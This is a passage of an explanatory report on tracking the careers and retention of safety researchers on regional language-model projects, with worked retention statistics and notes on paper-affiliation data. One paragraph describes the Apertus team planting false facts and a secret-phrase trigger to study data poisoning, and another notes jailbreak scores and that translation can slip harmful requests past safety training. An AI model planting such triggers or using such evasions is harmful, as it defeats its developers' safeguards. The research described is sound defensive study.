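# Where safety researchers from regional AI model projects go next: measures, evidence and limits

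## What are regional model projects, and why ask where their safety researchers go?

A regional model project is a team that builds a large language model mainly for one country, region or language group, with or without state money. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply. The best-known ones come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Regional projects exist partly because those models can handle smaller languages, local law and local custom poorly, and partly because some governments do not want public services to depend on a foreign supplier. Models built with national control as a stated aim are usually called "sovereign". *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) lists Canada,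 France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries attempting sovereign AI.

Some of the people on these teams are safety researchers, meaning that their documented work on the model concerns preventing harmful behaviour through safety data, testing, safeguards or alignment (getting a model to act as its makers and users intend). They might next join a frontier lab, a national safety institute (a public body that tests or studies advanced AI models for a government), a startup, a university or another company in the same city. Some take jobs unrelated to safety.

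### How the projects differ

A government can build a model inside a ministry, through a public research institute, or through a company it can steer. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments written by a group that includes leaders of the Singaporean and Swiss projects, treats all three as building because the state keeps control over how the model develops. The difference is larger for staff, because it determines who employs them and often for how long.

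South Korea's science ministry started a national AI model contest in June 2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By August 2026 three teams remained: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. State support at that stage was mostly computing power, worth about 40 billion won per team for six months (An, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, a Korean-language account of the ministry's briefing). Judges gave up to 40 points for benchmark results, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user assessment. Safety was not a separate category, though the benchmark or expert scores may have included it. The ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027, and a separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) should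 begin a month later (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). A safety researcher on one of these teams works for a company that has other business, so the end of state support would not necessarily end the job, though it may well change the work.

In India the state backs private companies without owning them. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, chose Sarvam AI as one of 12 organisations to develop domestic models and is supporting it with ₹246.72 crore (about 2.5 billion rupees) in money and computing. The company sells speech, document and customer-service products in Indian languages and works with public bodies such as the national identity authority. Staff at such a firm depend on its commercial plans as much as on government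 support. The Bureau's factsheet is promotional and does not cover safety staff.

Switzerland's Apertus comes from a public research consortium of two technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and training text in 1,811 languages. Its language coverage extends far beyond Switzerland, but the project's leaders cite national AI capability as a motive, so Apertus is regional more in purpose than in reach. Turnover also means something different at a university, because doctoral students leave when they graduate, however well the project is going.

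The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates makes the Falcon models, and AI Singapore makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. Both are state-funded institutes with their own staff. Lu and colleagues think the main difficulty for governments is competing with technology companies that can offer the same experts high pay. They add that some countries rely on international talent, while others may not be able to. This matters when interpreting departures, because someone who leaves a Gulf institute may be returning to their home country.

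### What safety staff do

The work depends a good deal on whether a team trains its own model or adapts someone else's. The SEA-LION team trained its first version, a pair of small models, from scratch, but built the second and third versions by training open models further on regional text.

A team that trains a model from scratch can begin its safety work with the training text. The Apertus developers filtered out toxic passages and personal information. They acted this early because anyone can download an open-weight model like Apertus, train it further and remove safety behaviour added at the end. A team that adapts another group's model cannot control the original training text, so it has to concentrate on the later stages.

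One of those later tasks is writing refusal data, which pairs requests the model should turn down with suitable replies, in the languages that users write in. English examples only partly meet this need. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most safety work concentrates on English and generalises poorly to other languages, and that translating a harmful request can sometimes get it past a model's training.

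Testing has the same problem. The SEA-LION team found no good test sets in Lao or Khmer and had to build its own benchmark. Automatic grading was of limited use because a model must already be good at Khmer to grade answers in it. So people who know both the language and the technology have to do this work, and they are hard to replace.

Two Korean datasets are examples of local safety data. For *AssurAI* (2025), specialists in AI, education and psychology selected 35 risk factors from existing international lists, based on general validity, relevance to Korean society and how easily they could construct data on them. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a test for models that handle more than text, has one part that reorganises scenarios from an existing benchmark and another built around Korean cultural risks. People who do such work are safety researchers of a regional model project only if they also work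 on the project's model, and plenty of local safety data may come from people who do not.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the larger Apertus model scored 10.3 when testers asked directly and 36.2 when they used jailbreaks, which are prompts people had written to get round a model's refusals. Lower scores are safer. The team also ran a safety test in 12 languages, while the later stages of training had covered 149. To check for dangers that standard tests miss, staff wrote prompts by hand on subjects such as weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in lesser-used languages. They saw room for improvement but nothing that justified delaying the release.

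The developers did not try to make Apertus resistant to jailbreaks. They left that to whoever runs the model in a product, who can add a safeguard model, a separate system that screens requests and replies. Building and tuning safeguard models is therefore another kind of safety work, and an organisation that did not train the main model can do it.

Alignment research in the stricter sense is less common in the published descriptions, but Apertus has an example. Its developers planted a small number of false documents in the training text to study data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model through its training data. Some documents stated false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact. Others paired a secret phrase with replies in German, to train the model to switch language whenever the phrase appeared. The developers wanted to learn whether these effects survive the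 later stages of training. Few academic groups can run this experiment, because few train a large model from beginning to end.

These tasks need not have their own job title. The Apertus contribution statement lists contributors under pretraining, pretraining data, post-training, evaluations and infrastructure, with no heading for safety. The same person may have tested for toxic output one month and for translation quality the next.

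### Leaving, staying and coming back

"Brain drain" means a lasting net loss of skilled people from one country to others. If ten researchers leave a country and twelve equally skilled ones arrive, there is no net loss. If the ten come back after three years, the loss did not last. "Brain circulation" describes that second pattern, in which people leave, keep up ties through joint papers, visits or advice to former colleagues, and later return. In the first year or two after a departure, drain and circulation can look the same.

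Retention is measured for a cohort, a fixed list of people defined at one date and followed afterwards. Project retention is the share of the cohort still working on the same model project. Country retention is the share still working in the same country, for any employer. Field retention is the share still doing safety work, anywhere. The same job change can count as a loss on one measure but not on another.

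| What the researcher does next | Project retention | Country retention | Field retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the project, drops safety tasks | Stays | Stays | Leaves |
| Joins the national safety institute at home | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
| Takes a product job at a local company | Leaves | Stays | Leaves |
| Joins a frontier lab's safety team abroad | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |
| Joins the same team from the lab's local office | Leaves | Stays | Stays |

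In the last row, the researcher still lives and pays tax at home, but the work belongs to a foreign company, so country retention does not reliably measure national benefit. Low retention does not prove a brain drain either, because the measure covers only the people on the original list and leaves out newcomers.

A case from Apertus shows how widely the measures can differ. One name on the project's pretraining-data list matches that of a doctoral student at ETH Zurich whose personal website in 2024 described research on making AI systems safe. A later version of the site lists the student as a safety researcher at Anthropic who has nearly finished the doctorate and whose interests include data poisoning of frontier models. If the new job ended the work on Apertus, the project lost someone who knew the subject of its most unusual safety experiment, but the field kept a researcher and may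 have gained, since the same expertise now applies to more capable models. It is unknown whether Apertus was harmed, and a student so close to graduating might have left anyway.

### Who wants the answer

Funders have the most obvious interest. *AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임* (An, 2026) reports that Eom Yeol, who heads AI policy at South Korea's science ministry, told a business audience in November 2026 that a small number of top people lead the field, and promised conditions that would let such people work in the country. That promise concerns country retention, so a researcher who left one of the contest's teams for another Korean employer would not break it. Singapore's reasoning was similar. The main motive for SEA-LION was to develop the skill of training language models within the country, so the funding was meant to produce skilled people as well as a model. A funder that wants to keep one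 particular model safe and up to date has more reason to track project retention.

The effect of a single departure is harder to estimate. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier model project by months or even years. They base this judgement on their experience of such projects, but several of them have an interest in the projects' funding, and the warning is only about architects. Losing a safety tester might not delay a project at all, but it could leave nobody able to check the model properly in Khmer.

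National safety institutes also have an interest in these moves, because they may hire the researchers who leave. They need people who have tested real models, preferably in the country's own languages, and a regional project is one of the few places outside a frontier lab where people can learn to do that. Institutes will often recruit from these projects, which then lose researchers even though the country and the field do not.

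Researchers choosing a first job also want to know what it leads to. Low retention at a project could be good news for them if former staff moved to safety posts they wanted, and bad news if they left because the funding ran out or because they were given no safety work. A retention rate alone does not distinguish these cases, so it also matters where staff went and why.

No published study appears to track safety researchers on regional model projects from one job to the next. The closest evidence covers AI researchers in general, single model teams whose members mostly did work other than safety, and individuals who have announced their own moves. The general figures can indicate how often AI researchers change jobs, but they cannot be used to estimate a rate for such a small group, whose members may have better outside offers than their colleagues or stronger reasons to stay.

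## How do you turn a team list into a retention rate?

Technical reports on regional models usually list the people who worked on the models. These lists are public and dated, and a project that releases several models will often publish several lists, so they are the obvious place to start. But not every contributor is a safety researcher. To calculate a retention rate, you have to decide who belongs in the cohort and what counts as leaving, and in a group this small those decisions can easily change the rate by ten percentage points or more.

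### Choosing the cohort

You can identify a project's safety researchers by taking everyone the technical report names in a safety role, everyone who wrote a safety paper that came out of the project, or everyone whose job title mentions safety. These rules can produce very different groups.

The role rule works on few reports. NAVER Cloud, a South Korean company, develops HyperCLOVA X mainly for Korean. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) lists more than 300 people, with apparently a single name under "Safety Lead". The safety work included red teaming (attacking the model with harmful requests to find its weaknesses), collecting safety data and having people rate the model's replies. That is too much work for one person, so the heading identifies the person in charge but leaves out most of those who did the work. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (January 2026) sorts its contributors under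 nine headings, from data to brand strategy, and no longer has one for safety, although the team followed the company's ethics guidelines to make the model safer.

Apertus has no safety heading either, so the role rule gives a cohort of zero despite all the safety work on the model. The safety-paper rule includes some of the people involved. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list the project's related publications, including *Going over fine web with a fine-tooth comb* (2025), on searching training text for problematic content. All three of its authors are on the Apertus list. Another related paper, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), is about models memorising their training text, which can expose private or copyrighted material. If memorisation counts as a safety problem, the cohort gains four more people. Two of them lead the whole project, and leaders often sign papers across a project's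 work, so their authorship does not show that they spent much of their time on safety.

A broader option is to count all 19 people listed under "Evaluations". But most of the evaluation chapter covers general ability and translation, and 11 of the 19 also appear under another heading. Only one of them co-wrote the paper on problematic content.

| Rule applied to the Apertus list | People in the cohort |
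|---|---|
| Named in a safety role | 0 |
| Author of the paper on problematic content | 3 |
| Author of that paper or the memorisation paper | 7 |
| Named under evaluations | 19 |
| Named under evaluations or author of either paper | 25 |
| Safety job title | Unknown, as the report gives no titles |

Some lists don't give roles. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), which describes a recent version of the Southeast Asian model, names 41 contributors in one paragraph. The team reported safety scores in seven languages, so somebody ran safety tests, but the role rule does not identify them. The right entry is "unknown", because a zero would suggest that the team had no safety staff.

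The safety scores come from a test set described in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), whose lead author appears to be one of the 41, so the safety-paper rule finds at least one person. The rule could still miss many others, because the native speakers who approved all of the test's 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses enter the cohort only if the paper lists them as authors.

It can also be hard to decide which papers belong to a project. *SEA-Guard* (2026) tried a SEA-LION model as a starting point for its safeguard models, but selected others that performed better in tests. Trying a project's model does not make someone a member of its team. Shared funding or a name on both contributor lists would be better evidence.

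The job-title rule requires a researcher to consult company websites or professional profiles. University titles usually give only a rank, so few people at EPFL or ETH Zurich would qualify, however much safety work they did. Applying the rule to current jobs also introduces a serious bias. A search for people who now have a safety title and once worked on Apertus will find those who left for safety jobs and miss those who left for a bank, which makes field retention look high. The ETH Zurich doctoral student who later joined Anthropic could belong to a cohort because the student's website described safety research in 2024, but the later job should not affect that decision.

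For most projects, the best main cohort is probably everyone who is listed in a named safety role or on one of the project's safety papers in documents from before the start date. This fits the definition of a safety researcher, but it favours people who publish, who may also get more outside offers. Repeating the calculation for a wider group, such as everyone listed under evaluations, would show whether the choice of rule affects the result.

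### Deciding what counts as a move

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) gives a usable definition of a move. The study compared yearly staff lists from US research universities and recorded a move when none of a professor's employers in one year was still their employer the next. It found 12,207 moves by 11,535 professors between 2011 and 2020.

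The study of how universities compete for professors excluded internal changes, courtesy appointments and exits from academia. That makes sense for its purpose, but excluding exits from the Apertus data would remove every university researcher who went to a frontier lab. The overlap rule is useful for tracking safety researchers only if exits also count as moves.

Even then it gives some odd results:

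| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Moves under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up one of two posts | EPFL and ETH | ETH | ETH | None |
| Changes jobs gradually | ETH | ETH and a lab | The lab | None |
| Goes on secondment | Company (working at an institute) | Company (working at an institute) | Company | None |
| Finishes an internship | Company | University | University | One |
| Employer changes hands | Company A | Company B | Company B | One |

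Four people on the Apertus list are affiliated with both EPFL and ETH Zurich. If one of them gives up the EPFL post, the rule correctly records no move, because both universities run the project. But the rule fails to record a real move when a researcher has one employer in year 1, adds a second in year 2 and has only the second in year 3, because each year's affiliations overlap with those of the year before. Part-time starts are common enough in academia for this to matter. The simplest remedy is to compare each year with the starting year as well as with the year before.

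A secondment is a temporary loan of staff. If a safety tester spends two years at a national safety institute instead of on the model but keeps the same employer, the overlap rule misses the change. If the institute becomes the formal employer for those two years, the rule records a move out and a move back, although both sides planned the return from the start. It helps to record where a person works separately from who pays them, and to note any agreed return date.

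Interns and residents are better kept in a separate cohort. Interns leave because their contract ends, and whether the rule records an intern's departure as a move depends on whether the university counted as an employer during the internship. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* lists 26 people in a residency programme and 11 interns, and including all 37 would make NAVER's team look much less stable than its permanent staff may be. Doctoral students raise a similar problem, but leaving them out of a university project like Apertus could remove much of the team, so there it makes more sense to report their results separately.

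After a takeover, a whole team could appear to change employers on the same day, even though nobody has left. This is a problem for anyone tracking the staff of the German developer Aleph Alpha. The old and new company should share one employer code. A separate column should record ownership, because the jobs may now serve a foreign company.

The overlap rule is also limited here because it measures whether people stay with their employer, not whether they stay on the model project. A NAVER engineer who leaves HyperCLOVA X to work on the company's search engine has not moved under the rule, but the project has lost that engineer. Measuring project retention requires evidence that people still work on the model, and the easiest evidence to get is the next contributor list.

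### Comparing one list with the next

*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 authors. Of those, 21 (68 percent) reappear in the September 2026 list, 17 months later. This is not quite the project's retention rate, because the ten missing people may have left, worked on another part of the project, or been outside collaborators from the start.

South Korea's SK Telecom provides a little more information, because an asterisk in its lists marks people whose affiliation has changed since they did the work. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) listed 60 people, ten of them with an asterisk. Seven months later, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) listed 43 people for the next model, which had government funding. Thirty-five of them had also worked on the first model, and none of those 35 had an asterisk in the first report.

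If everyone missing from the second list left the project, 58 percent stayed. If only the ten with an asterisk left, the figure is 83 percent. The other 15 may have moved to other work at SK Telecom, taken leave or had no part in the second model, but the lists don't show which. Eight people are new to the second list, and five of them already have an asterisk, perhaps because they were interns or had short contracts. These figures cover the entire team because the second list has no safety heading and the first only divides people into core and other contributors, without giving their tasks.

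Comparing names also takes care because the 2025 SEA-LION paper mostly puts given names first, while the 2026 list mostly puts family names first and sometimes adds a name. Only one of the 21 names is identical in both. Counting only exact matches would suggest that 3 percent of the team had stayed.

Common names can cause the opposite error. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) marks one person's work as done "while at NAVER Cloud", which suggests that the person had left. The same name appears in NAVER's January 2026 list without a mark, and in SK Telecom's list from the same month. It could belong to one person who changed companies and still received credit for earlier work, or to two or three different people. A name match is a lead to check against another source, such as a personal website or an announcement.

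### Coding destinations

For people who have left, it is better to record four things separately: the type of employer they joined, the country where they work, the country that controls the employer, and whether the new job involves safety. A single label such as "industry" or "abroad" is too crude, especially for people who join a frontier lab's local office.

For the type of employer, a workable set of codes would be:

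- same project
- other work for the same employer
- another regional model project
- frontier lab
- national safety institute or other public body
- startup
- other company
- university
- not working
- untraced

The third code is worth including because such moves probably happen. One name among NAVER's interns in January 2026 also appears in SK Telecom's August list, with an asterisk showing that the contributor had changed affiliation by the time the report came out. If this is the same person, they had earlier moved from one Korean project to another. Coding that move as "other company" would hide that their experience stayed in the same line of work.

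"Untraced" has to remain separate from "left". Someone without a recent public profile may be sitting at the same desk as before.

Deciding whether a new job involves safety is the most subjective step. Someone who joins a frontier lab as a "research engineer" could be building safeguards or making training faster. A paper, a team page or the person's own description can settle the question. Without any of these, coders should record the job as "unknown". Two people should code the cases independently and compare their answers. If they often disagree, the field retention rate depends too much on the coder to be very useful.

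A retention rate also requires dates, because a researcher's first destination can differ from a later one. Suppose a researcher leaves a project, spends six months at a university and then joins a frontier lab. The first destination is the university, but two years after the start the researcher is at the lab. Either measure is useful, as long as a table uses the same one for everyone.

### Setting the follow-up period

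The measurement period should start when the work took place, or at least at the same point for everyone. A report's publication date is convenient but comes late. Ten of the 60 contributors to SK Telecom's first report had already changed affiliation when it appeared. Of the original 60, 35 reappear in the second list, or 58 percent. Excluding the ten because they had "already left" raises the rate to 70 percent (35 of 50), even though nobody stayed longer.

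The follow-up period has to be the same for each team too. By December 2026, contributors to the first HyperCLOVA X report had had 32 months to leave after publication, compared with 15 for Apertus and 11 for SK Telecom's first report. A table showing who still works on each project today would tend to make the team with the earliest report look worst. A fairer comparison uses each team's retention rate after the same period, such as 12 months. In December 2026 that was possible for HyperCLOVA X and Apertus but not yet for SK Telecom.

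One year is too short to tell brain drain from brain circulation. A useful study would check the cohort after one, two and three years. Yearly checks would still miss anyone who leaves and returns between checks, so start and end dates are better when people publish them.

### Calculating the rates

In an invented cohort of 24 safety researchers, ten are still on the project two years after the start date. Six have joined frontier labs, three in a local office and three abroad. Two work for public bodies at home, three for local startups and two for local universities. One has not been traced.

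That leaves 23 people with known outcomes. Ten of them stayed on the project, so project retention is 10 out of 23, or 43 percent. Only the three people at labs abroad count as losses for country retention, which is therefore 20 out of 23, or 87 percent. If seven of the 13 people who left the project still do safety work, field retention is 17 out of 23, or 74 percent.

The untraced person makes the rate slightly uncertain. Dividing by 24 gives the lower limit if we count this person as having left the project, the country or the field, and the upper limit if we count them as having stayed.

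| Measure | Traced people | Rate | If the untraced person left | If the untraced person stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project retention | 10 of 23 | 43% | 42% | 46% |
| Country retention | 20 of 23 | 87% | 83% | 88% |
| Field retention | 17 of 23 | 74% | 71% | 75% |

With one missing person, the range is about four percentage points wide. With five, it would be about 21 points wide, which is one reason to try to trace the last few. People who give up research probably leave fewer public traces than people who join a well-known lab, so the true field retention rate is more likely to be near the lower limit.

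The 74 percent is also correct only if all ten people still on the project do safety work. If two of them have moved to other tasks, field retention falls to 65 percent. A government that wants people to work for domestic employers would not count the three people in a frontier lab's local office, which lowers the 87 percent to 17 out of 23, also 74 percent.

### How precise is a rate from 24 people?

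In the same cohort, six of 24 people, or 25 percent, joined frontier labs. That figure is nearly exact for this team, since only one person is untraced. But readers usually want to learn about similar teams, or the same team in another period, and 24 people is a very small sample for that. If two of the six had turned down their offers, the share would have been 17 percent.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small groups. With an observed share p, a group of n people and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are:

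(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.25 and n = 24, the midpoint is 0.284 and the distance to each limit is 0.165, so the interval runs from about 12 to 45 percent. Similar teams might lose one person in eight to frontier labs, or nearly one in two. The intervals for the retention rates are similarly wide, at 26 to 63 percent for the project, 68 to 95 percent for the country and 54 to 87 percent for the field.

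The method in most introductory textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar range here, 8 to 42 percent, but it breaks down when nobody in the group has made a particular move. If none of the 24 had joined a safety institute, its interval would run from zero to zero, as if such a move were impossible. The Wilson interval would run from zero to 14 percent, which reflects that an empty category in a small team is weak evidence that the career path is closed.

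Both methods assume that people decide independently, but colleagues often do not. A lab may hire three people who work well together, or others may start looking for jobs after one colleague leaves. Six people who left in two groups of three provide less information about the retention rate than six who left separately, so the uncertainty may be larger than the Wilson interval shows.

Combining several projects would narrow the interval, to about 18 to 34 percent if 25 out of 100 people joined frontier labs. But the combined group might contain Swiss doctoral students, Korean company engineers and staff of a Singaporean public institute, and a single rate might not describe any of them well. Showing each project's result next to the combined one would be sensible.

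### When observation ends early

So far everyone in the example has had the same two years to leave. In practice people join a project at different times, and some will have been there for only a year by the end of the study. Statisticians call their records censored because the study ends before we know what they do next.

Another invented group has 20 people, and the aim is to estimate the share who join frontier labs within two years. In the first year, two join labs and two leave for other destinations, so 16 remain. Four of the 16 started too recently to be observed beyond the first year. Of the other 12, three join labs during the second year.

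The simple calculation is five out of 20, or 25 percent. It counts the four recent joiners as not having gone to a lab within two years, although no one has observed their second year.

A measure called cumulative incidence uses each person only for the time when someone was observing them. After the first year, 10 percent of the group have joined labs and 80 percent are still on the project. Among those observed in the second year, three out of 12 join labs. Applying that rate to the 80 percent gives:

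0.10 + 0.80 × 3/12 = 0.30

The estimate is 30 percent, five points above the simple figure. In general, the estimate for a destination is the sum, over all periods, of the share still on the project at the start of the period multiplied by the share of observed people who then go to that destination.

The two people who left for other destinations need different treatment from the four recent joiners because the two have already left the project. A person's first move can go to only one destination, so the destinations compete. A common mistake is to treat people who went elsewhere as censored too, as if they might still leave the project for a lab. That gives 32.5 percent here, which is too high, and the error is larger when many people go elsewhere.

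One advantage of cumulative incidence is that the estimated shares for all outcomes add up to 100 percent. By the end of the second year, an estimated 30 percent have gone to labs, 10 percent have gone elsewhere and 60 percent are still on the project. Estimates that treat other destinations as censored can add up to more than 100 percent.

The 30 percent assumes that the four recent joiners would have behaved like the 12 people observed in the second year. They might not have, if they joined when labs were hiring heavily or had signed contracts that kept them longer. Without that assumption, anywhere from none to all four of them could have joined a lab, so the two-year share is between 25 and 45 percent. The simple calculation gives the lowest value in that range.

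The reason observation ended also matters. A recent joiner's record stops because the study ended, which probably has little to do with that person's plans. But someone who deletes an online profile or stops publishing may well have done so because of a new job. Cumulative incidence cannot correct for that, so the estimate still needs upper and lower limits to account for untraced people, as in the first example.

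### Choosing a comparison group

Suppose a project keeps 43 percent of its safety researchers for two years. That rate may be normal for AI engineers in the same city, or for university staff on two-year contracts. To learn whether safety researchers are especially likely to leave, we need to compare their retention with that of similar people in other jobs over the same period.

The closest comparison group is usually colleagues listed in the same report who did not work on safety. They had the same employer, the same funding and a similar local job market. If 45 percent of them also stayed, the cause probably affected the whole project. If 75 percent stayed, something about safety work may be drawing people to other jobs or giving them reasons to leave.

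The choice of comparison group can greatly affect the result, as Yan and Ni found when they studied whether moving to another university makes professors more productive. Compared with a broad group that included 208,168 professors who had not moved, those who moved published about 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year afterwards, relative to a baseline. But their output had already been rising before the move. The difference almost disappeared when Yan and Ni compared them with professors of the same department and academic rank who had similar PhD dates and earlier output.

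Such close matching requires a lot of people. Even with their large database, Yan and Ni found suitable matches for only 6,837 of the 11,535 professors who moved. A model team of 60 is too small to match on four characteristics at once. Contract type and career stage are probably the most important, so doctoral students should be compared with doctoral students, and permanent engineers with permanent engineers. After that, it would help to match on the date people joined.

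Contributor lists make it hard to separate safety researchers from the comparison group. At Apertus, people listed under post-training may have written refusal data without appearing under any safety label. If they are counted in the comparison group, any real difference in retention will look smaller than it is, because that group will include some safety researchers. Analysts can put people whose tasks are unclear in a third group, calculate retention without them, and then recalculate it with them added to each of the other groups in turn.

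Comparing safety researchers with their colleagues cannot reveal a problem that affects both groups. If a lab hires away half of a project, the two groups may leave at the same rate. To detect the loss, a study would also need to compare them with a team at another organisation, preferably in the same country and over the same months.

Small numbers also make comparisons with colleagues uncertain. Suppose 45 of 75 non-safety colleagues stayed, or 60 percent, compared with ten of the 23 safety researchers. The gap is 17 percentage points, but a 95 percent interval for the difference, based on the two Wilson intervals, runs from a retention rate 6 points higher for the safety researchers to one 37 points higher for their colleagues. A single team would need a larger gap, or many more people, to show that its safety researchers are more likely to leave.

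## What can author affiliations on papers show?

Contributor lists can show that someone worked on one model and not on the next, but not where the person went. Research papers can help show where, because they usually print an employer next to each author's name. If a researcher's 2024 papers give a university in Zurich and their 2026 papers give a company in London, they have probably changed jobs and countries.

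Studies of scientists' moves used to rely on CVs, surveys and population statistics. In 2003, Laudel proposed affiliations on papers as a more systematic source, according to *Scientific mobility indicators in practice* (2018). Large studies became possible only when software could tell apart authors with similar names. An early example, *International Scientific Migration and Collaboration Patterns Following a Bibliometrics Line of Investigation* (2012), confirmed that affiliations are useful but recommended adding CV data, because the method depends entirely on publications.

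### From a team list to a career history

You start by finding a model's technical report in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, authors and institutions, and noting the profile linked to each author's name. A profile groups all the papers that OpenAlex attributes to one person. You then list the affiliations on each person's papers by year and look for changes. Starting from the report is safer than searching for a name, because a search also returns other people with the same name.

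OpenAlex builds the profiles automatically. Its help page, *Disambiguation*, lists six signals that the software weighs: similar names, shared co-authors, institutions, research topics, citation patterns and ORCID, an identifier that researchers can register for themselves. Using institutions can hide job changes, because two papers are less likely to end up in the same profile if they list different employers. Someone who moves may get two profiles, neither of which shows the move. Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues (2018) used different matching software in *The many faces of mobility*, but expected their figures to understate mobility for this reason.

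*Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the sorting step. It reconstructs the careers of 157,471 people who had an Indian affiliation at some point. When two consecutive papers list the same institution, it assumes that the author worked there throughout the time between them. One astrophysicist's papers list an Indian research centre until February 2002 and a Dutch university from February 2003. The move happened some time between those dates, but the exact date is unclear because the record comes from papers rather than contracts.

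Siraj and colleagues kept only people with 10 to 200 papers, to remove implausible profiles. This filter is reasonable in a national study, but on a model team it would exclude many doctoral students and engineers, including people who test models and rarely publish.

The last step is to decide which changes count as moves. The overlap rule from the study of US professors also works for countries. A person has left if none of the countries listed on their papers one year appears the next year. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues used such breaks to separate migrants from "travelers", who add a foreign affiliation but keep their home one. Among nearly 16 million authors who published between 2008 and 2015, 3.7 percent were internationally mobile, and 72.7 percent of those were travelers. Counting every new foreign affiliation as a departure would therefore greatly exaggerate brain drain.

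### The DeepSeek studies

The fullest study of a single model team is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. It traces everyone named on five papers that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released between January 2024 and January 2025. This includes data annotators and business staff, and the study does not separate out safety researchers. DeepSeek is also a regional model project only in a loose sense, because its models compete with those of the frontier labs.

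The papers had 223 authors. Zegart and Johnston found OpenAlex profiles for 211 of them and affiliations for 201. More than half of the 201 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at a US institution at some point, 31 of them for a single year. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers that added two later papers.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
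|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The share of authors with a purely Chinese career barely changed, but the two figures aren't comparable enough to show a trend. The update used a stricter rule for including authors and had affiliations for only 76 percent of them, compared with 90 percent in the 2025 study. Depending on the careers of the people without affiliations, the share among all authors could be from 50 to 60 percent in the 2025 study and from 41 to 65 percent in the update.

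The bigger problem for measuring retention is that both studies mainly cover where DeepSeek's authors had studied and worked up to the time of the papers. According to the update, 70.3 percent of the authors with international careers ended up in China, but many presumably returned before they joined DeepSeek, so this does not measure how well the company keeps its staff. Measuring that would require looking up the 223 authors from the 2025 study again a year or two later.

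One result does look like evidence of retention. In the 2025 study, 31 people had signed all five papers, and in the update, 31 had signed all seven. If both counts are right, these are the same 31 people, because anyone who signed all seven also signed the first five. But people can still be listed after they leave, as the asterisks in SK Telecom's reports show.

This group's affiliations also changed in an odd way. In 2025, 14 of the 28 people with affiliations had been only at Chinese institutions, and in 2026 this was true of 10 of the 31. Some of them may have gone abroad, or OpenAlex may have added earlier stays abroad that it had missed. OpenAlex may also have added other people's papers to some of the profiles.

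### Did 30 researchers leave China?

In their 2025 study, Zegart and Johnston placed 171 of the 201 authors in China and the other 30 abroad, half of them in the United States. They collected their data in February 2025, only weeks after DeepSeek released the last of the five papers. All but 22 of the 223 authors had signed that paper, so at least eight of the 30 placed abroad had signed it.

The listed institutions make so many departures harder to believe. The study marks 13 US institutions as current affiliations. They include Google and several universities, but also Boston Children's Hospital, the healthcare provider Health First and the US arm of the drug company Otsuka. The past affiliations include ORCID itself and Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind widely used copyright licences. It seems more likely that software mistook an ORCID link or a licence notice for an employer than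 that a DeepSeek author once worked at one of these organisations. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found a similar mistake in a paper whose listed affiliations included organisations from its funding section and an apparently unrelated South Korean pharmaceutical company.

Four of the 201 authors had no recorded Chinese affiliation, although they had co-written a Chinese company's papers. They may have been outside collaborators, or OpenAlex may have missed their affiliation with DeepSeek and given them the career of someone with the same name. The study also describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States. The usual accounts of his life place his career in China, so this also looks like a mix-up.

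Some of the 30 may not be errors. A student could have finished an internship at DeepSeek and gone back to a university abroad, and the affiliation with Google could be a new job. Without checking each person, we can only say that false exits (departures that appear in the data but did not happen) make up at most 15 percent of the sample, the share if all 30 were errors. This limit applies only to this sample, and teams with other kinds of names could have more false exits or fewer.

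Mistaken profiles could also affect the study's conclusions about talent. The 49 authors with US affiliations averaged 2,168 citations, about twice the average for all authors, and Zegart and Johnston regard them as central contributors with skills and connections from American institutions. But a profile that combines two people will usually show more citations, and often more countries, than either person's own profile would. Such profiles may explain some of the link between time in the United States and citations.

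### How often does OpenAlex confuse people?

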